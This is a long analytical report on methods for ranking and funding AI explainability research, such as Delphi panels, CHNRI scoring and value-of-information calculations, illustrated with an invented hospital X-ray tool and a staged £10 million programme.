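In *Establishing Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Approaches in Dermatology*, Ramessur, Carson and colleagues used three rounds to rank research questions. In the first, 101 clinicians submitted 429 questions, which a steering group of 15 merged into 110. In the second, 150 participants each rated a random 30 of these from 0 to 5. In the third, 78 participants rated the same questions again after seeing the group's average scores.

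In the last round, 78 people rated 30 questions each, so a question received about 21 ratings on average. If individual ratings typically vary by one point, the margin of error on a question's average is about 0.4 points either way. The averages are therefore precise enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not fourth place from ninth.

Growing agreement between rounds can be misleading too. In Duke AI Health's *2024 Delphi Study during the Duke Summit on AI for Health Innovation*, engineers and health staff preferred different answers in the first two rounds and largely converged in the third. They may have learned from one another, or some may have just moved towards the majority. Asking people to explain each change would help show which happened.

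### James Lind Alliance partnerships

The James Lind Alliance, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research funds, includes patients and carers as partners in setting research priorities. *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Drury, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of the process: a survey to collect unanswered questions, a second survey to rank them, and a workshop to agree on the final list.

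Keogh, Neilson and colleagues (2026), in *Research priorities for intensive care*, ran a modified version in Queensland, Australia. Fifty-five people submitted 136 questions. The organisers merged duplicates, removed those that existing evidence answered, and cut the list to 30. In the second survey, 83 people chose their top ten, giving ten points to the first and one to the last. Three patient or family representatives and 11 clinicians then discussed the results in small mixed groups, ranked the questions, changed groups and ranked them again. They finished with 12 priorities.

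The check against existing evidence is especially useful for explainability, because a panel that skips it may ask for research that has already been done, such as studies of whether doctors like heat maps. Recruitment was the weakness in Queensland, where only four of the 64 people who gave usable answers to the first survey were patients or family members.

Leaving patients out can change the ranking. *Identifying research priorities for pituitary adenoma surgery* found that the top ten priorities of patients and their supporters shared only three items with those of health professionals. Patients prioritized long-term outcomes, quality of life and communication, while professionals wanted better diagnosis and new techniques. For the X-ray model, patients might well rank a usable record of the decision above a heat map they will never see.

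### What exercises on medical AI put first

| Exercise | Participants | Top items |
|---|---|---|
| Ramessur and colleagues, AI in dermatology | Clinicians | Interpreting magnified images of the skin; monitoring moles and other lesions in high-risk patients |
| Keogh and colleagues, intensive care | Mostly clinicians, some patients and family | Safe and effective use of digital and decision-support tools, including AI; when to start, continue or stop treatment |
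| Duke AI Health, AI in health care | Engineers and health staff | Lack of trust as the main barrier; documentation as the main area of impact |

None of these lists ranks explanations first. When Ramessur and colleagues left out the questions about cancer, clinicians' priorities shifted to triage, workflow, support for primary care, communication between teams and accuracy across skin tones. This suggests that dermatology staff want AI to help with particular tasks more than they want explanations of its outputs. But the exercise concerned uses of AI, so it is weak evidence about how they would rank ways to catch AI errors.

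The intensive care result is more encouraging for researchers who study safeguards, but the top-ranked question is too broad to help choose between safeguards. A reader study of heat maps, a monitoring system and a new electronic chart could all count as answering it. The result also may not hold elsewhere, since partnerships in Britain and Canada gave digital technology less priority. Duke's finding about trust is a reason to fund research on acceptance, not on catching errors.

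According to *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* (Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan, 2025), common criticisms of these exercises include their vagueness, their cost and their small effect on what gets funded. However, *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that researchers have addressed most of the priorities on a 2015 list. The network that wrote the list also ran much of the research, which probably helped. A funder who wants a list to influence research should involve the people who will spend the money and do the work.

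### Scoring ideas one criterion at a time

*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes a method named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. The organisers first define the setting and the criteria. Dozens of experts then propose ideas, which the organisers merge into a list. The experts judge each idea separately on each criterion, answering yes, no or sometimes "maybe", or leaving the box blank if they don't know. An idea's score on a criterion is roughly the percentage of answers that are yes, and its overall score is the average across criteria.

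The invented scores below show how two explainability proposals might compare on the five standard criteria.

| Criterion | Reader study of an existing heat map | New explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Research can answer the question | 90% | 50% |
| The result would be effective | 40% | 45% |
| Hospitals could deliver and afford it | 70% | 50% |
| It could greatly reduce illness | 30% | 50% |
| It would make care fairer | 40% | 35% |
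| **Average** | **54%** | **46%** |

The reader study ranks higher if all the criteria count equally. If the funder gives the possible reduction in illness three times the weight of each other criterion, the two proposals tie at 47%, and at any higher weight the new method ranks higher. This ranking method makes the choice of weights visible, whereas in a workshop it may stay hidden in the discussion.

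However, averaging has a serious flaw because it can favour research that nobody believes could succeed. An idea that scored 0% for answerability and 80% on everything else would average 64% and beat both proposals. A minimum score for answerability would prevent this.

Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers. The World Health Organization's influential 2009 exercises on child deaths had 13 to 45 scorers. A stable ranking would change little if more experts of the same kind were added, but it may still be wrong. Scores also cannot distinguish between ideas ranked close together. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, 34 experts gave 157 ideas scores from 41% to 90%, an average gap of a third of a percentage point between neighbouring ideas. The confidence intervals at both ends of the list were more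 than ten points wide.

The experts in the 2009 exercises mostly favoured research on using existing treatments and knowledge better. Their preference is an imperfect argument for studying how hospitals use the heat maps they already have, because the experts already had treatments that worked, while the benefit of heat maps is still in doubt.

Sixteen representatives of funding organisations ranked the top ideas from those exercises and divided an imaginary $100 among them according to what their agencies would support. Their preferences often differed from researchers' and from one another's. Rudan concludes that organisers should involve funders early.

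Language models can now also propose and score ideas quickly and cheaply. But when Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026) gave five models the same prompts in *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, the priorities the models produced differed. A language model may help fill gaps in a list of candidates, but a funder who uses one to rank proposals should check whether another model gives the same order.

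### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving, compare whole problems by how much good a solution would do, how easy progress is and how little others spend. They usually score each by judgement, but in principle the three multiply to give the good done by an extra pound:

good per extra £ = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % rise in funding) × (% rise in funding ÷ extra £)

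The terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose it would be worth £100 million to end the harm from model errors that doctors miss, and funders now spend £2 million a year on testing safeguards with doctors. An extra £1 million is a 50% rise. If every 10% rise solves 0.5% of the problem, the extra money solves 2.5% of it, which is worth £2.5 million. If funders were already spending £50 million, the same £1 million would be a 2% rise, and its benefit would be worth only £100,000.

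A small team can do this in an afternoon, so it is useful for discarding weak areas early. It is much less reliable for choosing between two good proposals, because an error in any of the three guesses directly affects the result. Low spending can also mislead, since others may have studied the problem carefully and found no way to make progress.

DARPA argues that companies neglect the problems AI Forge covers. This argument is more convincing for experiments with military operators than for mechanistic interpretability, which leading AI companies already fund.

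### Value of information

A value of information calculation starts from a decision and asks how much better it would be, on average, after a study. Suppose a health system may add explanations to its X-ray tool. It thinks there is a 40% chance that they bring a net benefit of £5 million, mostly from avoided misdiagnoses, and a 60% chance that they bring a net loss of £4 million. The expected result is

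0.4 × £5m − 0.6 × £4m = −£0.4m

so without more evidence, the health system declines and gets nothing.

If it knew for certain whether the explanations help, it would add them only if they do. It would then have a 40% chance of gaining £5 million, so perfect information is worth £2.0 million, which is the most that any study of this question could be worth.

A real trial makes mistakes. With 80% power, it detects a true benefit four times out of five. With a 5% false positive rate, it wrongly recommends harmful explanations one time in 20. The health system adds the explanations only after a positive result, so the trial is worth

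0.4 × 0.8 × £5m − 0.6 × 0.05 × £4m = £1.60m − £0.12m = £1.48m

If the trial costs £0.6 million, it is worth £0.88 million after its cost.

If the law requires the explanations, the health system will add them whatever the trial finds, so the trial is worth nothing for this decision. It may still guide their design. If the health system doesn't know which of two lawful designs is better, and the better one is worth £1 million more, choosing at random would be right half the time. Knowing for certain would therefore be worth £0.5 million, which is still less than the trial costs.

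### How the ranking changes

Suppose the trial takes two years, and a second team offers a six-month reader study for £0.2 million. The reader study is less reliable, with 60% power and a 10% false positive rate. By the same calculation, it is worth £0.96 million, or £0.76 million after its cost. The table shows each proposal's value after its cost when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Two-year trial | Six-month reader study | Better choice |
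|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £0.88m | £0.76m | Trial |
| 20% chance of benefit | £0.04m | £0.08m | Reader study, barely |
| 60% chance of benefit | £0.32m | £0.04m | Trial |
| 80% chance of benefit | −£0.60m | −£0.20m | Neither |
| Half the hospitals act on the result | £0.14m | £0.28m | Reader study |
| Twice as many hospitals act on it | £2.36m | £1.72m | Trial |
| 30% chance each year that the tool is replaced | £0.13m | £0.60m | Reader study |
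| The law requires explanations | −£0.60m | −£0.20m | Neither |

The chance of benefit before the study, known as the prior, matters because a study is most useful when the decision is close. Adding the explanations breaks even when the chance of benefit is about 44%. At a prior of 80%, the health system would add them without a trial, and would still add them after a negative result, which would leave a 46% chance of benefit. The trial covers its cost for any prior between about 19% and 67%, so a funder doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 35% or 45%.

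The published evidence gives only a rough idea of the prior. Jackson and colleagues found a benefit in five of 13 studies (38%), which is close to the 40% assumed here, but a gain in accuracy may not be worth the extra staff time. Their review also found that explanations often, though not always, increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. The prior for a particular tool should depend on how often it errs and what its explanations look like when it does. A CHNRI score of 40% should not be used as the prior, because it means only that about 40% of the experts' answers were yes.

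The number of hospitals matters because a trial costs the same however many use its result. If 20 hospitals share the benefit equally, the trial is the better choice only if at least 16 of them would act on the result. Before the trial, a funder can ask hospitals whether they would add or remove explanations based on the result. Hospitals that have already signed a five-year contract probably would not.

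### When the tool changes before the trial ends

If the tool has a 30% chance of being replaced each year, the chance that it is still in use is 84% after six months but only 49% when the results of a two-year trial are available. That difference is enough to rank the shorter study well above the trial, even though the shorter study is less reliable. The calculation still overstates the trial's relative value, because it ignores the benefit that patients miss while the health system waits for an answer.

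Studies in this field are often out of date by the time they are published. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists appeared in 2026 but tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Priority-setting exercises can be just as outdated. The dermatology Delphi began in May 2022, before ChatGPT was public, and its results came out four years later.

A result can still be useful after the tool is replaced. If there is a 50% chance that the finding also applies to the new tool, the value of the two-year trial, net of its cost, rises from £0.13 million to £0.50 million. Findings about people are more likely to carry over than findings about one model's accuracy. For example, in experiments with very different models, explanations have tended to make people accept more wrong advice. But a result that depends on how often a particular model errs, or on what its mistakes look like,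 may not hold after a software update.

A funder can therefore ask each applicant which of the trial's conclusions would still hold if the company replaced the model halfway through. An applicant who cannot name any should propose a faster study.

### The case for some speculative work

Value of information calculations favour studies that inform decisions someone can already name, so they can undervalue basic research, which often informs decisions nobody has thought of yet. For example, before researchers ran the randomisation test on heat maps, a funder would have struggled to name a hospital decision that the result would change.

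The numbers are also hardest to estimate when the funding decision depends on them most. For example, no panel of experts can reliably tell a 2% chance of success from a 0.5% chance. But if a £0.3 million project could produce a method worth £50 million, its expected value is £1 million at 2% and £0.25 million at 0.5%, so the funder should support it only in the first case.

Averaging reviewers' scores also works against unusual ideas. If two reviewers give a proposal ten out of ten and three give it four, it averages 6.4 and ranks below a proposal that all five score at seven. The divisive proposal may still be the better choice, because a funder with many projects can accept several failures for each large success.

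In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) says the US National Science Foundation will experiment with "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the panel might reject. The agency is also expanding short exploratory grants, which have applications of only a few pages and quick decisions, on the grounds that researchers can often test exploratory ideas quickly and cheaply.

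Applicants can label a weak proposal speculative to escape scrutiny. A funder can limit the damage by reserving a fixed part of its budget for speculative proposals, so that they compete with one another and not with trials whose value it can estimate. It can also start with small grants. For example, a team with a new kind of heat map could have six months to show that the map changes when the model does, and that it reveals a planted flaw, before the funder pays for a larger project.

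The argument is strongest for health funders, who mostly pay for evaluations of existing tools. UKRI's explainability call already consists entirely of speculative work, so its next £1 million would probably add more if spent on tests with users.

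## What research is needed and how to fund it

Explainability research produces far more methods than tests of them. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide for classification errors to explain.

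Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle what explanations are for, and how to tell whether they work, before adding many more methods. Guo, Ustun and Hullman similarly complain in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that researchers design explanations without thinking hard about how anyone will use them.

### Eight research needs

The table states the main gaps as questions that a funder could pay researchers to answer. Each stopping result applies to one kind of explanation in one kind of task.

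| Need | Question | Suitable study | Result that would end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with professionals | Do users catch more errors than with the output alone? | Reader study with a realistic share of wrong outputs | Two studies each rule out a 10-point rise in the catch rate |
| Explanations designed to be checked | Can users find a mistake faster than they can solve the case? | Timed test with right and wrong outputs | Checking takes as long as starting afresh |
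| Faithfulness tests for written explanations | Do the reasons mention what changed the answer? | Edit one fact at a time and compare answers and reasons | Scores fail to predict how the model responds to new edits |
| Comparison with rival safeguards | Does the explanation do better than other help at the same cost? | Reader study with an arm for each safeguard | A cheaper safeguard catches as many errors with no more overrides |
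| Live clinical use | Do more patients get the right treatment? | Trial that randomises wards | A large trial rules out a worthwhile gain |
| Tools for developers and auditors | Do teams find faults they did not suspect? | Models with hidden flaws, half the teams using the tool | Ordinary testing finds as many |
| Shared cases with known model errors | Do findings hold when other teams repeat them? | Several teams use the same cases | Results on these cases do not predict results on new ones |
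| Systems that act over many steps | Can users find the step that went wrong? | Recorded runs with known faults | Automatic checks find the faults and users add nothing |

Experiments with professionals have the broadest support. Suh and colleagues call for more tests with people, and Pičulin and colleagues call for better ones. Jackson and colleagues ask researchers to record what clinicians think of a system, what they do with its advice and how well they perform. Only five of the 45 studies in their review measured all three.

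In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) object to studies that only compare an explanation with none, because the authors expect any explanation to look better than none on most measures. Explanations often failed to improve accuracy in the clinical experiments, so this expectation is too strong for that measure. It is still a fair warning about satisfaction surveys and a good reason to include a placebo explanation.

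Researchers should also record users' final decisions. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI that rates teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in its output and 10% of its correct ratings, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing correct output (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%).

Fok and Weld's argument about verification supports explanations designed to be checked. So does *The XAI alignment problem* (2023), a position paper proposing that explanations should look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* offers some evidence for this. In its mushroom-picking experiment with 501 people, explanations seemed particularly effective when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification.

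Developers can pursue this aim only so far. If an explanation looked odd whenever the model was wrong, software could detect the oddness and withhold the output, and no doctor would need to see it. The most promising explanations are therefore those that let the doctor use information the model lacks, such as a blood result or findings from her examination of the patient.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that researchers have proposed several incompatible definitions of faithfulness for written explanations. A practical measure would be the share of edits that change the model's answer and are mentioned in its explanations, out of all edits that change the answer. If 200 edits to patients' notes change the diagnosis and the explanations mention 120 of them, the score is 60%. A model that listed every fact in the notes would score 100%, so the test also has to count how often the explanations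 cite edits that made no difference.

Researchers are more likely to compare explanations with other safeguards if funders require it, because a team that has developed an explanation method gains little from testing an alternative that might do better. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that popular explanation methods did not improve the real decisions its researchers studied. The researchers recommend also trying kinds of help that do not explain the model.

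Researchers need to study AI tools in live use because clinicians may ignore a tool that did well in an experiment. Jackson and colleagues cite two hospital studies, one on blood clots in children and one on emergency triage. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. *Toward a responsible future*, from a working group on AI in health care, adds that hospitals lack established methods for evaluating AI tools before and after deployment.

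Afroogh and colleagues reject post-hoc explanations for users but still want tools that help developers analyse models. There is demand for such tools. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 53% had used explanations for debugging, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Tests of new tools are also often small. For example, only three experts evaluated *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for examining weather models. Three experts are enough to find out whether a display is readable, but too few to find out whether it helps a team find more faults.

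### Systems that act over many steps

An AI agent plans a task, uses software tools and takes a series of actions. A hospital agent, for example, might fetch a patient's records, read the X-ray report and draft a treatment order. If it fetches the wrong patient's blood results, every later step may still follow sensibly from them. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining each action separately cannot show why the whole run failed.

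*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared feature attributions with checks on the record of what an agent did. Attributions showed which general behaviours were associated with success, but only the checks could reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. The checks also showed that agents had lost track of the task's state 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. A language model did the checking, so the result does not show that a person could find the same faults.

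People overseeing AI agents may not have time to check every step. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) observes that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps than users can review, which may discourage them from overseeing it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes research on explaining agents as narrow, largely industry-led and mainly about detecting and debugging failures. Public money would therefore add most by testing whether people can spot an agent's errors before approving its actions, such as a treatment order based on the wrong blood results.

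### Matching needs to ways of paying

| Instrument | When the funder pays | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator grant | In advance, for a plan | New methods and faithfulness tests | Pays the same whether or not users benefit |
| Milestone contract | As the team passes agreed tests | Reader studies and developer tools | A badly chosen milestone is hard to change |
| Prize | After a team meets a target | Finding hidden flaws in models | Excludes teams that cannot pay their own costs |
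| Advance purchase commitment | When a product meets a specification | Checkable explanations for a well-defined task | Needs a specification that predicts benefit |
| Shared infrastructure | Once, for many users | Case sets and recorded agent runs | Goes out of date |
| Procurement rules | When a public body buys a tool | Error reporting and follow-up in live use | Suppliers may do the minimum |

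Prizes and purchase commitments work only if the funder can measure success. The catch and override rates in the ward doctor's requirement give the funder a target. A team could meet that target by choosing test cases with easy errors, so the funder has to choose the cases and keep them secret until the test.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American pilot that gives researchers access to computing, is a model for shared infrastructure. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) reports that $30 million of federal money attracted, among other contributions, $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft and $30 million in support from Nvidia. The Center argues that universities have better incentives than companies to study explainability but lack the computers. For reader studies, clinicians and cases with confirmed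 diagnoses are scarcer than computing, and hospitals could contribute both.

A shared set of model errors needs upkeep because it applies to only one version of one model. When a company updates its X-ray model, the new version gets different images wrong. The X-rays and diagnoses can be reused, but someone has to run the new version on the whole collection and sort the outputs again.

Funders can also test their own funding methods. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*, the US National Science Foundation is matching the size, speed and length of awards to the research, and plans to assess whether this affects the quality and ambition of the results.

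### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists memo on interpretability makes three recommendations to the US government. It focuses mainly on the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems, and calls for a better understanding of them partly so that agencies will adopt these systems.

It calls on the government to make interpretability a strategic priority in the national AI research plan, and to fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and purchase commitments. The government has taken some steps towards this. IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the 2025 AI Action Plan's promises of a DARPA programme and the inclusion of interpretability in the research plan. DARPA has since developed AI Forge with the National Science Foundation.

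Grants are a reasonable way to support research this uncertain. But the memo's main examples of benefits are updating outdated facts in a model, removing secrets it has memorised and blocking attempts to bypass its safeguards. Developers would make all these changes, so none depends on a user noticing a wrong output. Tax credits are harder to justify than grants, since a tax office would have to decide which systems count as interpretable.

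The second recommendation is for agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations to sign research agreements. They would attack systems used in high-stakes settings, then use interpretability to fix the weaknesses they found. This is the strongest of the three proposals because it starts from known failures, so researchers can compare how quickly teams find the cause using interpretability tools and using ordinary testing. AI Forge only partly meets this recommendation, because companies and agencies help set the questions but its awards go to universities.

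Finally, the memo recommends that federal buyers prefer interpretable systems, for example by counting a lack of understanding against a system. It acknowledges that this requires ranking systems by interpretability, that defining such a ranking is "currently challenging", and that standard measures may be premature.

This admission undermines the proposal for now. Suppose a hospital can buy one tool for £1 million, or an equally accurate one with heat maps for £1.05 million. If the hospital compares them after adding a 10% penalty to the price of the tool without explanations, that tool is treated as costing £1.1 million, so the hospital buys the one with heat maps. If the heat maps only make doctors more trusting, the hospital has spent an extra £50,000 and its doctors catch fewer errors.

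A buyer can avoid the problem by asking for results instead of a ranking. Each supplier would report how often users like the hospital's own catch the model's errors and how often they wrongly override it, on cases the hospital chooses. For models that use tables of data, the buyer could also ask how accurate the best inherently interpretable model is.

### A £10 million programme in stages

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recommends a series of studies like those for new drugs, in which success in a small study leads to a larger one and researchers publish the failures too. An invented programme for the X-ray case might look like this:

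| Stage | Projects | Cost of each | Total | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New explanation methods | 20 | £150,000 | £3 million | 1 year |
| Reader studies | 6 | £500,000 | £3 million | 18 months |
| Clinical trials | 2 | £2 million | £4 million | 3 years |

This spends the whole £10 million and leaves nothing for a shared case set, which the reader studies need from the start. Funding 17 methods instead of 20 would free £450,000 for the case set.

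To reach a reader study, a method has to pass faithfulness tests that the funder runs on models the team has not seen. For heat maps, there could be three:

- The map changes substantially when the funder randomises the model's weights.
- Covering the regions it marks changes the output more than covering random regions of the same size.
- Across 20 models, it reveals at least eight of ten planted flaws and raises a false alarm on no more than two of ten sound models.

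The funder should use these scores to set a minimum standard, not to rank methods, because small differences in faithfulness had no clear effect on users in Baer and colleagues' experiment. If more than six methods meet the minimum, the funder should prefer those whose explanations most often look wrong to doctors when the model's output is wrong.

A reader study would have five arms: no AI, the output alone, the output with the explanation, a placebo explanation and the best rival safeguard. Paying the clinicians, 73 in each arm, would cost about £122,000, based on the reading time and pay assumed for the earlier three-arm trial. That would leave £378,000 for staff, recruitment and analysis.

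An explanation passes this stage if, compared with the output alone, it raises the catch rate by at least 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and does not raise the override rate. It should also do better than the placebo and at least as well as the rival safeguard.

A trial needs one more condition, because model errors are a small share of cases. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and doctors override 10% of its right outputs. If an explanation raises the catch rate from 40% to 50%, wrong decisions fall only from 150 to 140 per 1,000 patients. For an 80% chance of detecting that, a trial needs

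*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ (0.15 − 0.14)² ≈ 19,400

patients in each arm, and more once the calculation allows for similarities between patients on the same ward. If one wrong decision in ten causes serious harm, detecting the fall in harm would take about 224,000 per arm. A fall from 150 to 120 wrong decisions needs only about 2,000. The funder should therefore reserve its two trials for explanations that prevent at least 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 in the reader study. The main outcome should be wrong treatment decisions, with serious harm monitored as a safety measure.

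### Whether the gates choose the right projects

Suppose four of the 20 methods would help doctors. If 60% of those four and 22.5% of the other 16 pass the faithfulness tests, an average of six methods will reach doctors, and 2.4 of them will be useful. Choosing six at random would give an average of 1.2 useful methods. The tests double that number, but they also reject an average of 1.6 of the four useful methods.

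If faithfulness scores don't predict usefulness, the gate spends money on tests that work no better than choosing methods at random. There is some reason to worry that they don't, because Baer and colleagues cite one experiment on images that found no relationship between such scores and how well people and AI performed together, and another that found no clear link with people's ability to predict the AI's output. The funder can check by giving one of the six reader studies to a method chosen at random from those that failed. If that method does as well as those that passed, the tests need replacing.

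Some explanations might be useful even though they fail faithfulness tests. For example, a written rationale might point the doctor to a decisive blood result that the model never used. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when the user only needs to know whether to rely on an output. A team that argues this for its own system should be able to skip the tests, provided it does not present the explanation as showing how the model reached its answer.

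The objection to gates is stronger for basic research. Deep learning advanced through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of why, and explainability might advance the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could clearly measure progress by how well their models predicted, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure. Their reply is a good reason to require tests from teams that promise to help users.

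A team that wants to know how a network represents a lung would learn little from a test with doctors, and Moshkovitz and colleagues largely exempt such work from their criticism. The funder could reserve five of the 20 method grants for basic research and judge those projects by whether researchers can use the findings to correctly predict what happens when they change a component of the model. The projects would not compete for reader studies until someone proposed a use for their findings.

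### Conditions to write into awards

Funders have to set conditions before they award money. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, examined 40,514 notices of American federal grants outside defence and intelligence. They identified 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged its use, but only nine programmes with criteria or conditions specific to AI. Agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. After housing officials used cameras bought with a crime-prevention grant to track tenants by facial recognition, the housing department said the officials had broken no rules, and it could ban automated surveillance only in later grants.

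| Condition | What the award should require |
|---|---|
| Preregistration | Before recruiting anyone, the team publishes its main outcome, sample size, share of wrong outputs and analysis plan |
| AI-alone arm | One group sees the output without the explanation, and the team also reports how accurate the model is with no human involved |
| Both error rates | The team reports the catch rate and the wrongful override rate separately, with confidence intervals |
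| Release of cases | The team deposits the cases, correct diagnoses, model outputs, explanations and anonymised decisions |
| Null results | The team publishes within a year of finishing, whatever it finds |

"AI alone" can mean either of the comparisons in the second row, and a study needs both. The model's own accuracy shows whether doctors improve on it, and reporting it takes no extra work because the team already knows which outputs are wrong.

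Releasing cases is the hardest condition to meet, because X-rays and notes can identify patients. The team should ask at the start for permission to share the cases, and deposit them where only approved researchers have access. It should withhold some cases even from those researchers, so that a company cannot train its model on the cases later used to test it.

The requirement to publish null results needs a financial incentive. Bateyko and Levy note that agencies seldom reclaim funds from grantees who stray from their stated goals, so threatening to reclaim them may not persuade anyone. A funder could instead hold back the last 10% of the grant until the results are public. On a £500,000 reader study that is £50,000, which gives the team a reason to write up a disappointing result.
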